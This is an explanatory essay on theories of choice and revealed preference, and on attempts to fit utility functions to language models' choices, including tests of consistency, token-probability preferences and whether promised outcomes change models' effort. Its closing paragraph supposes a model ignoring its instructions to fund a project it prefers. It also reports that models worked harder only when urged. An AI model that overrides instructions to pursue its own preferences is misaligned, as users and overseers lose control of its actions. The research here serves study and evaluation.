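In 2011, the psychologist Ivo Vlaev and colleagues classified theories of choice by whether the brain calculates value. In value-first theories, the brain computes a value for each option and chooses the option with the highest value. In intermediate theories, the value it computes for each option depends on the other options. In comparison-only theories, it chooses by comparing options directly and may not need values.

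*Decision by sampling*, published by Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown in 2006, proposes that people judge an amount by comparing it with others they remember, without using a stored scale. Suppose someone judging a prize remembers payments of £2, £5, £8, £15 and £40. A prize of £10 exceeds three of them, £20 exceeds four and £50 exceeds all five. The first £10 adds three to the count and the next £10 adds only one, so an observer would conclude that she values extra money less as the prize grows. If she instead remembers £12, £14, £16, £18 and £60, then £10 exceeds none of them and £20 exceeds four. She counts the smaller payments when she chooses, but she has no fixed utility for £10, and one utility function may not fit her choices on both occasions.

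The *priority heuristic*, which Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed in the same year, is a sequence of steps. For gambles that can only win money, a person:

1. compares the lowest prizes, and takes the gamble with the higher one if they differ by at least a tenth of the top prize;
2. otherwise compares the chances of the lowest prize, and takes the gamble with the smaller chance if they differ by at least 10 percentage points;
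3. otherwise takes the gamble with the higher top prize.

These steps produce the Allais choices without her multiplying or adding anything. The lowest prizes in A and B are £1 million and nothing, which differ by more than a tenth of £5 million, so she takes A. The lowest prize in both C and D is nothing, and its chances, 89 and 90 per cent, are too close to decide the choice, so she compares the top prizes and takes D.

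The heuristic can also produce a cycle of preferences. Consider three gambles: a 30 per cent chance of £50, a 36 per cent chance of £48 and a 42 per cent chance of £46, each paying nothing otherwise. Someone who follows the heuristic prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because the chances in each pair are close and the earlier gamble has the larger prize. But she prefers the third to the first, because its chance of winning is 12 percentage points higher. So no utility function can represent the preferences of someone who always follows the heuristic.

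Hayden and Niv report a case where rules of this general kind predict choices better than a utility function does. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, winning $1 if that takes one toss, $2 if it takes two, $4 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible result adds 50 cents to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, yet people won't pay even $10 to play. A utility function can explain this only if it flattens so quickly that it fails to predict their other choices.

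But Sripada points out that people tend to rely on a few features when those are enough to find the best option, and to weigh more of them when they aren't. He cites a model by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths in which people learn how much each strategy is worth in each kind of problem. Experiments with four learning scenarios supported this model over three simpler ones. These findings suggest that people encode the values of strategies, which they could do without storing values for the options themselves.

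### Comparing sweetness with sweetness

In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) tested whether monkeys combine an option's features before comparing it with another. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and probability of delivery. Separate bars showed the two features, and each bar's colour indicated whether taller meant better or worse.

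If the monkeys first combined the features of each drink, they should have found choosing harder when the two bars for the same drink followed opposite rules. If they compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, they should have found choosing harder when the bars for the same feature followed opposite rules. On trials where one drink was better in both respects, the monkeys were less accurate only when the bars for the same feature followed opposite rules.

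Recordings from 322 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fitted the same explanation. At any moment, about 10 per cent encoded both features of the chosen drink, while 20 to 30 per cent encoded a single feature. Almost none encoded both features of the rejected drink, although some should if the brain compares two overall values. When a monkey looked at a bar, neurons tended to encode the value of the feature that bar represented, minus the value of the same feature in the other drink.

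Comparing features separately can still lead to the same choices as comparing totals. If s and p are the weighted scores for the sweetness and probability of drinks A and B, then

(s_A + p_A) − (s_B + p_B) = (s_A − s_B) + (p_A − p_B).

A monkey that adds up the two differences on the right chooses as if it had computed both totals on the left. A utility function can represent its choices between the drinks. The monkey encodes values for the features, but it need not encode the value of a whole drink. However, it is not maximising expected utility, which requires multiplying the value of a drink by its probability. Perkins and Rich found that a weighted sum of sweetness and probability fitted the choices better than their product.

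The display may partly explain why these results differ from those of the juice experiments. Ballesta and colleagues showed each offer as a single group of coloured squares, where the colour indicated the type of juice and the number of squares indicated the amount. Perkins and Rich showed the features as separate bars, which made it easy to compare one feature at a time. Monkeys might therefore combine features in the juice task but not in the task with bars.

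## Utility functions fitted to the choices of language models

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Developers then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers can give such a model hundreds of thousands of choices, far more than a human or animal subject could face, between any options that can be described in a sentence. But the number of choices is still finite, while the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to a ranking of every possible lottery.

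### What a finite list of choices can show

A finite list of choices cannot violate continuity, because it always leaves some smaller probability untested. Economists therefore have separate theorems for finite data. The best known, which Sydney Afriat published in 1967, is about a consumer who spends a budget on several goods at changing prices.

Suppose that on Monday a tea costs £2 and a bun £1, and a customer buys two teas. On Tuesday a tea costs £1 and a bun £2, and she buys two buns. If we write (teas, buns) for what she buys, she chose (2, 0) at prices (2, 1) and (0, 2) at prices (1, 2), and spent £4 each day. On Monday she could have bought two buns and a tea for the same money. If she always prefers more of either good, then

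(2, 0) ≿ (1, 2) ≻ (0, 2).

On Tuesday she could have bought two teas and a bun, so

(0, 2) ≿ (2, 1) ≻ (2, 0).

Together these form a cycle, so no utility function that increases with both goods fits her purchases.

In Afriat's framework, a purchase x is *revealed preferred* to y if the consumer bought x when y cost no more, or if a chain of such purchases leads from x to y. The consistency condition, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, she never bought y when x cost strictly less. Afriat's theorem states that her purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes each purchase the best she could afford. A concave utility function gives a mixture of two bundles at least the corresponding average of their utilities.

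To find such a function, we look for a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase xₜ, made at prices pₜ, such that for every pair of purchases

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ),

where pₜ·x is the cost of x at those prices. The number uₜ is the utility of the purchase, and λₜ is roughly the value of an extra pound on that day. For the customer in the café, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible.

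If the numbers exist, we can define U(x) as the lowest value of uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ) over all the purchases. The inequalities guarantee that U(xₜ) = uₜ. Anything else she could have afforded on day t cost no more than xₜ, so its utility is at most uₜ. The harder part of the theorem is proving that the numbers exist whenever her choices satisfy GARP.

Afriat later added an *efficiency index* to measure how serious a violation is. For a number e between 0 and 1, we count x as revealed preferred to y only if y cost at most e times what the consumer spent on x. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. On both days in the café, she spent £4 and the rejected bundle cost £2, so the contradiction remains for every e above 0.5 and disappears at 0.5. Her index is therefore 0.5, while a consistent consumer scores 1.

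The index can be 1 even when purchases violate GARP. If both goods had cost £1 on Monday, two buns would have cost the same as the two teas she bought. Her purchases would still violate GARP, but any e below 1 would remove Monday's comparison, so the index would be 1. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proves that such ties have probability zero if the prices come from independent continuous distributions and the consumer always spends her whole budget.

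Other indices measure how much money a trader could extract from the customer. In the original example, a trader who bought each good on its cheap day and sold it to her on its expensive day would make £4 from the £8 she spends. These indices detect every violation, but a tiny change in what she buys can change them sharply.

### Beliefs and utilities from the same purchases

In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved a counterpart to Afriat's theorem for choice under uncertainty. Suppose an agent can buy tickets, or fractions of tickets, that pay £1 if it rains or £1 if it stays dry. On two occasions she makes these purchases:

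| | Price of rain ticket | Price of dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60p | 30p | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 30p | 60p | 4 | 5 |

Her purchases satisfy GARP, because the first cost £2.40 and at those prices the second would have cost £3.90, so she could not have afforded it. Therefore some utility function over pairs of payoffs fits them.

But suppose we also require her to maximise expected utility, with the same beliefs both times and with each extra pound worth no more to her than the last. On the first occasion, money in the rain cost twice as much as money in dry weather, yet she arranged to have more of it, so she must think rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. By the same reasoning, her second purchase implies that she thinks dry weather at least twice as likely as rain, so no single belief about the weather is consistent with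 both purchases.

Echenique and Saito's condition generalises this reasoning. It applies to any list of pairs of payoffs in which the first payoff is larger than the second, and each state and each occasion appears as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones. Dividing the ticket price for the larger payoff by the price for the smaller one gives a ratio for each pair, and the product of these ratios must not exceed 1.

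In the example, the pairs are 3 and 2 from the first occasion and 5 and 4 from the second, and the product is (60/30) × (60/30) = 4. Balancing the list cancels out the agent's unknown beliefs and the value of an extra pound on each occasion. The purchases satisfy the condition if and only if they all fit some probability function that gives every state a positive probability, combined with an increasing and concave utility function for money.

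### Testing and training with consistency

Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes using these theorems to evaluate and train language models. A program generates budgets and prices, the model divides each budget, and the developer computes a penalty that is zero when the choices are consistent. For Afriat's test, the penalty is 1 minus the efficiency index.

Andrews defines a similar index for Echenique and Saito's test, counting one payoff as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by e. The contradiction in the ticket example arises only if 3e > 2 and 5e > 4, so it disappears at e = 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2.

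The method compares the model's choices only with one another, so it doesn't need people to label the right answers. Because the theorems hold in both directions, if a model passes, no other test of the same data can show that it violates the same standard. Developers can also describe one problem in several ways and count disagreements between the answers as violations. Andrews recommends assigning the model a role, such as weather forecaster, and testing consistency within that role, since it is not clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

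A model could satisfy every axiom of subjective expected utility and still have absurd beliefs and a terrible utility function. The consistency tests would not penalize a model that always bought whatever did the most harm, so Andrews proposes them as an addition to other methods of training and evaluation.

An early application was to GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) gave it budgets in four areas, including risk and food, and found average efficiency indices above 0.997, higher than people achieved in comparable experiments. But the problems had only two goods and fairly few budgets, which gives a model fewer opportunities to make inconsistent choices. Andrews found no study that had applied Echenique and Saito's condition to a language model.

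Inconsistency can also be exploited. Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) constructed money pumps against language models with intransitive preferences and Dutch books against models with incoherent probabilities. They also tried to remove these weaknesses by correcting the models' answers afterwards.

### A utility that varies from answer to answer

A language model may choose the trip over the book in one answer and the book over the trip in the next. A *random utility model* treats this variation as noise, by supposing that the utility of each outcome varies around an average. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), independently of the other outcomes. The probability of choosing x over y is then

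P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the trip has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3, and the book has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.4. The denominator is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, so the model chooses the trip with probability Φ(0.8), or about 79 per cent.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models available by early 2025, including GPT-4o (2024). They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted the means and standard deviations to the combined answers.

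The fit improved with the models' capability, as measured by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the most capable models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in 25 per cent of sets, because 2 of the 8 possible patterns of answers are cycles. The most capable models are clearly far from random, but 500 outcomes contain about 20.7 million sets of three, so even a rate of 0.5 per cent would mean over 100,000 cycles. An observer could treat these as noise or as a sign that one ranking is not enough to describe a model's preferences.

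Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities inside the models. They trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict the mean and standard deviation of each outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as accurately as the fitted utilities did. Because the probes worked from descriptions of single outcomes, this suggests that the models contain information about the ranking before they compare the options. But a probe only reads the activity. To establish that the models encode a utility, researchers would also have to change the activity and find that the choices changed to match, as Ballesta and colleagues did with a current in monkeys.

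### Choice frequencies and risk

The means in a random utility model come from how often the agent chooses one outcome over another, while von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities come from the risks it accepts, so the two scales need not match. Suppose a model chooses £101 over £100 in 99 per cent of its answers and the trip over the book in 79 per cent. If every outcome has the same standard deviation, the fitted gap between the two sums of money is about 2.9 times the gap between the trip and the book. The model chooses £101 reliably because the comparison is easy, yet it might refuse to risk anything for the extra pound and risk a great deal to get the trip instead of the book.

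Separate standard deviations can reduce the problem, because the random utility model can then give the money a small utility gap and very little noise, but the remaining gaps may still not measure willingness to take risks. If an agent never varies its answers, the frequencies are all 0 or 100 per cent and determine only the order of the outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues therefore included lotteries among the options. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the fitted utilities of its outcomes. The average difference was smaller in more capable models. They found the same trend for lotteries without stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election, where the model had to judge the chances of individual candidates. So in more capable models, the scale fitted to choice frequencies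 is closer to one that represents preferences over risky options. But a model with a small average error could still violate expected utility systematically in particular choices, such as those Allais devised.

### Forced answers and improved options

A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot express a lack of preference, so its answers can hide gaps in its preferences like the charity director's. Mazeika and colleagues used the models' average confidence in their choices as a proxy for completeness, and found that it rose with capability. This confidence measures how decisively a model answers, but a model could give the same forced answer every time and still say, if allowed, that the options were incomparable.

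Slightly improving one option gives more information, as adding free dictionaries did for the director. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had another language model write seven versions of each, from clearly worse than the original to clearly better. They kept 100 sets that passed checks by people and by a third model. They then asked the model being tested to choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. If a model has stable values, improving an option should never make the model choose it less often. A set therefore passed against an alternative if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

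For the three sizes of GPT-5.4, a model from 2026, the shares of comparisons that passed were:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

"Reasoning" means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It helped every version, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. The middle model did best in both columns, so consistency did not rise steadily with size, although the earlier results might have suggested that it would.

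The test is strict because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. But Ajayi and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable word each time, which should remove most random variation. A flat line also passes, so a model would score as consistent if it chose an option half the time against some alternative, however good or bad the version. An agent that could not compare the two might behave the same way.

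Tests of moral choices also show that consistency depends on the questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports results for five models, each given 12 sets of moral dilemmas that varied in severity and option order. The choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles in 36 of the 60 cases. The model also followed the ranking decisively, with probabilities of at least 90 per cent, in only 8 cases. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, did best. Its choices fitted a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, and it followed the ranking decisively in 6 of those.

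### Tests of the four axioms

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' choices satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Some questions stated a clear goal, while others left room for interpretation and tested only whether the model had coherent preferences. Across several model families, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that did not. Tak and colleagues consider models without reasoning too inconsistent to be used in economic or game-theoretic settings.

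They then examined one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B from 2025, in more detail. When choosing between a certain sum and a gamble, it switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble's average payoff exceeded the certain sum. It weighted probabilities almost exactly as stated, and its fitted utility for money was nearly a straight line. A model that calculated average payoffs would behave this way, and Qwen3-4B's written reasoning may contain the calculation. Such a model would be closer to Clara than to Anna, at least for gambles over money.

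The same model strongly preferred a known 50 per cent chance to an unknown one. This is compatible with expected utility if the model believes the unknown chance is below 50 per cent. The model would violate Savage's axioms if it also preferred the known chance when the unknown gamble paid out on the opposite result, since the two unknown chances cannot both be below 50 per cent. Andrews points out that a developer may want some caution about unknown odds, in which case a test based on weaker axioms would be more suitable.

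Tak and colleagues also induced simulated emotions. When a prompt told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the odds were strongly in its favour. Adding a pattern associated with fear to the network's internal activity had a smaller effect, and made the model's fitted utility for money flatten as the sums grew. Both methods slightly reduced consistency with the axioms. The second method did change an internal state and lead to different choices, but that state was associated with fear and not with the value of a particular option. The results show that a fitted utility function may describe a model only under a certain prompt.

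### One ordering or several

A random utility model attributes every cycle to noise around one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether several rankings would predict the answers better than one. They used seven open-weight models: Qwen 2.5 14B, from 2024; DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 3 7B, from 2025; and Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, from 2026. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, choosing which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life.

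Chawla and colleagues first looked for violations of *strong stochastic transitivity*. This condition requires that if a model chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, it chooses X over Z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Nearly every combination of model and task had more violations than sampling error could explain under a single ranking. The result held when they kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

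Their null hypothesis assumes that every item has the same kind of noise. Mazeika and colleagues allowed each outcome its own standard deviation, and unequal noise can produce these violations even if the agent has a single ranking. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.3 and 0.4. The agent chooses Y over Z 84 per cent of the time, but X over Z only 63 per cent of the time, because X is much noisier. The violations alone therefore don't refute Mazeika and colleagues' model.

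A cycle of majorities does conflict with their formula, in which x beats y more than half the time exactly when x has the higher mean, because means can't form a cycle. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, which tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. If these majorities are not sampling errors, no set of means and standard deviations can produce them.

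Chawla and colleagues' alternative resembles the board whose three members each had a transitive ranking. Before each answer, the model in effect draws one of several rankings, with fixed probabilities, and then follows it with some noise. If the board's three rankings each have probability ⅓ and there is no noise, X beats Y two thirds of the time, Y beats Z two thirds of the time, and Z beats X two thirds of the time. In full, the probability of choosing i over j is

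Σ πₖ[αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)·1/(1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))],

where πₖ is the probability of ranking k, θᵢₖ is the score of item i in it, and αₖ is the chance of answering at random. This is close to one critic's description of an agent with incomplete preferences, who picks a utility function at random and then maximises it.

To check that the extra rankings were not fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues withheld a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers. In most cases, several rankings predicted at least as well as one. The improvement was largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas, while GPT-OSS 20B's weights were spread as widely as if it used nearly four equally.

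A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the US cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, although its actual position is 19th. The question has a correct answer, so the disagreement reflects confusion about Denver rather than conflicting values. Confusion could also explain some of the differences in moral answers. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that affects related items together, and that nobody has independently confirmed the rankings, for instance by examining the models' internal activity.

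### Reading preferences from token probabilities

An experimenter with access to a model's internal scores doesn't need to ask a question repeatedly. A language model gives every *token*, a word or part of a word, a score called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If uA and uB are the logits of the answers "A" and "B", then

P(A)/P(B) = exp((uA − uB)/τ),

where τ, the temperature, controls how random the answers are. At a temperature of 1, a difference of 1.1 makes "A" about three times as likely as "B". Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly the formula of a standard random utility model, with the logits as the average utilities.

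The match is automatic for a single question, because any two nonzero probabilities correspond to some difference in logits. It does not show that the network values the options, just as a 0.99 probability of pressing the left lever is not an estimate of the number of pellets. Evidence of a stable utility function has to come from comparing answers to different questions.

Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models that did not reason before answering. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 and two versions of Llama 3.1 date from 2024. Two versions of Qwen 3, Ministral 3, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite date from 2025, and Gemma 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet from 2026. For the seven models with public parameters, they read the logits directly. For the others, they estimated the probabilities mainly from repeated answers. Each question offered investments with different average returns μ and standard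 deviations σ, both in per cent. They fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a positive β means that the model dislikes risk.

Suppose a model can choose between an average return of 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. The terms in brackets are 136 and 1,044, so the model should choose the riskier investment if β is below 6/908, or about 0.0066. Every model had a positive β, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Qwen should therefore take the riskier investment and Ministral the safer one. A client who let a model decide would get a different portfolio depending on which company's model she used.

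All the models preferred investments with higher returns and less risk, and their preferences changed smoothly as the numbers changed. Between 86 and 100 per cent of their choices among three investments were transitive. But these results are averages over both orders of the options. When both options were the same investment, most models strongly favoured one label, and several scored close to 0 out of 1 for treating the labels equally. Averaging makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent, so on a close question the fitted utility describes the averaged answers better than the answer a user would get.

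Adding a third investment that was worse than both others also changed the models' odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. The models scored between 0.12 and 0.92 on a scale where 1 means no change. Buchanan and Foster call the condition tested here the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom for lotteries. Their "completeness" score is narrower than the completeness axiom. It measures how much probability a model gives to the permitted answers, so a model that always replied "A" would score perfectly.

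*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found similarly high consistency in ten older systems, versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 from 2023 and 2024. It reported violations of transitivity only in versions that developers had trained further for conversation. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any next-word predictor must have intransitive preferences because of how it works. High scores on a sample of questions can't rule that out. But outputting next-word probabilities does not by itself make preferences intransitive, since a network could in principle calculate the expected utility of each option and give the better one's label the higher probability. The argument therefore has to depend on what the probabilities represent or how the network learns them.

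Training can move a model towards a chosen utility function. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow their formula with β set first to 0.0001, which is almost neutral about risk, and then to 0.0045. Its choices closely matched both targets. Buchanan and Foster calculated the utilities themselves and used them to set the probabilities the model was trained to learn.

### Offering models what they prefer

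If a utility function describes what a model wants, it should help predict what the model does when its work can affect which outcome occurs. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with DeepSeek V3.2, from 2025, and six models from 2026: GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted the same kind of random utility model as Mazeika and colleagues to the language models' choices between policies, and between saving lives in different countries, religions or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of withheld choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and topic.

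They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each pair of entries, one promised outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry in each pair was better without seeing the promise.

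Across 8,400 pairs, the entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so the result is compatible with no effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The judges could detect better work. When Zhou and Ackerman kept the promised outcome the same but urged the model to do its best, its entries won 76.8 per cent of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" led to a win rate of 61.2 per cent. Promised outcomes could also make a difference if they were harmful, as entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no promised outcome. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid helping, so this effect may come from that training rather than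 the fitted utilities.

An expected-utility maximiser might write equally well for both outcomes if it preferred each of them to losing and better writing had no downside for it. It would then always write as well as it could. The models' work improved when they were urged to try harder, so they had not been doing this. If extra effort has a downside, a maximiser should make more effort for a more valuable prize. The result therefore counts against using the fitted utilities to predict how hard a model will work, although they predict its answers to direct questions well.

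Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that the utilities extend beyond forced choices. When they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the most capable models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. But a model that answers such a question is still reporting a choice between outcomes. Writing a better essay to bring about a preferred outcome is a different task, and a model might write equally well whichever outcome was at stake.

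An observer could include the quality of the essay in the description of the outcome and fit a new utility function that gives weight to following instructions and hardly any to the sponsor's project. That function might predict both the answers and the essays. But it would differ from the original function in what it implies the model would do if it could fund the project by ignoring its instructions, a choice that Zhou and Ackerman's experiment did not offer.
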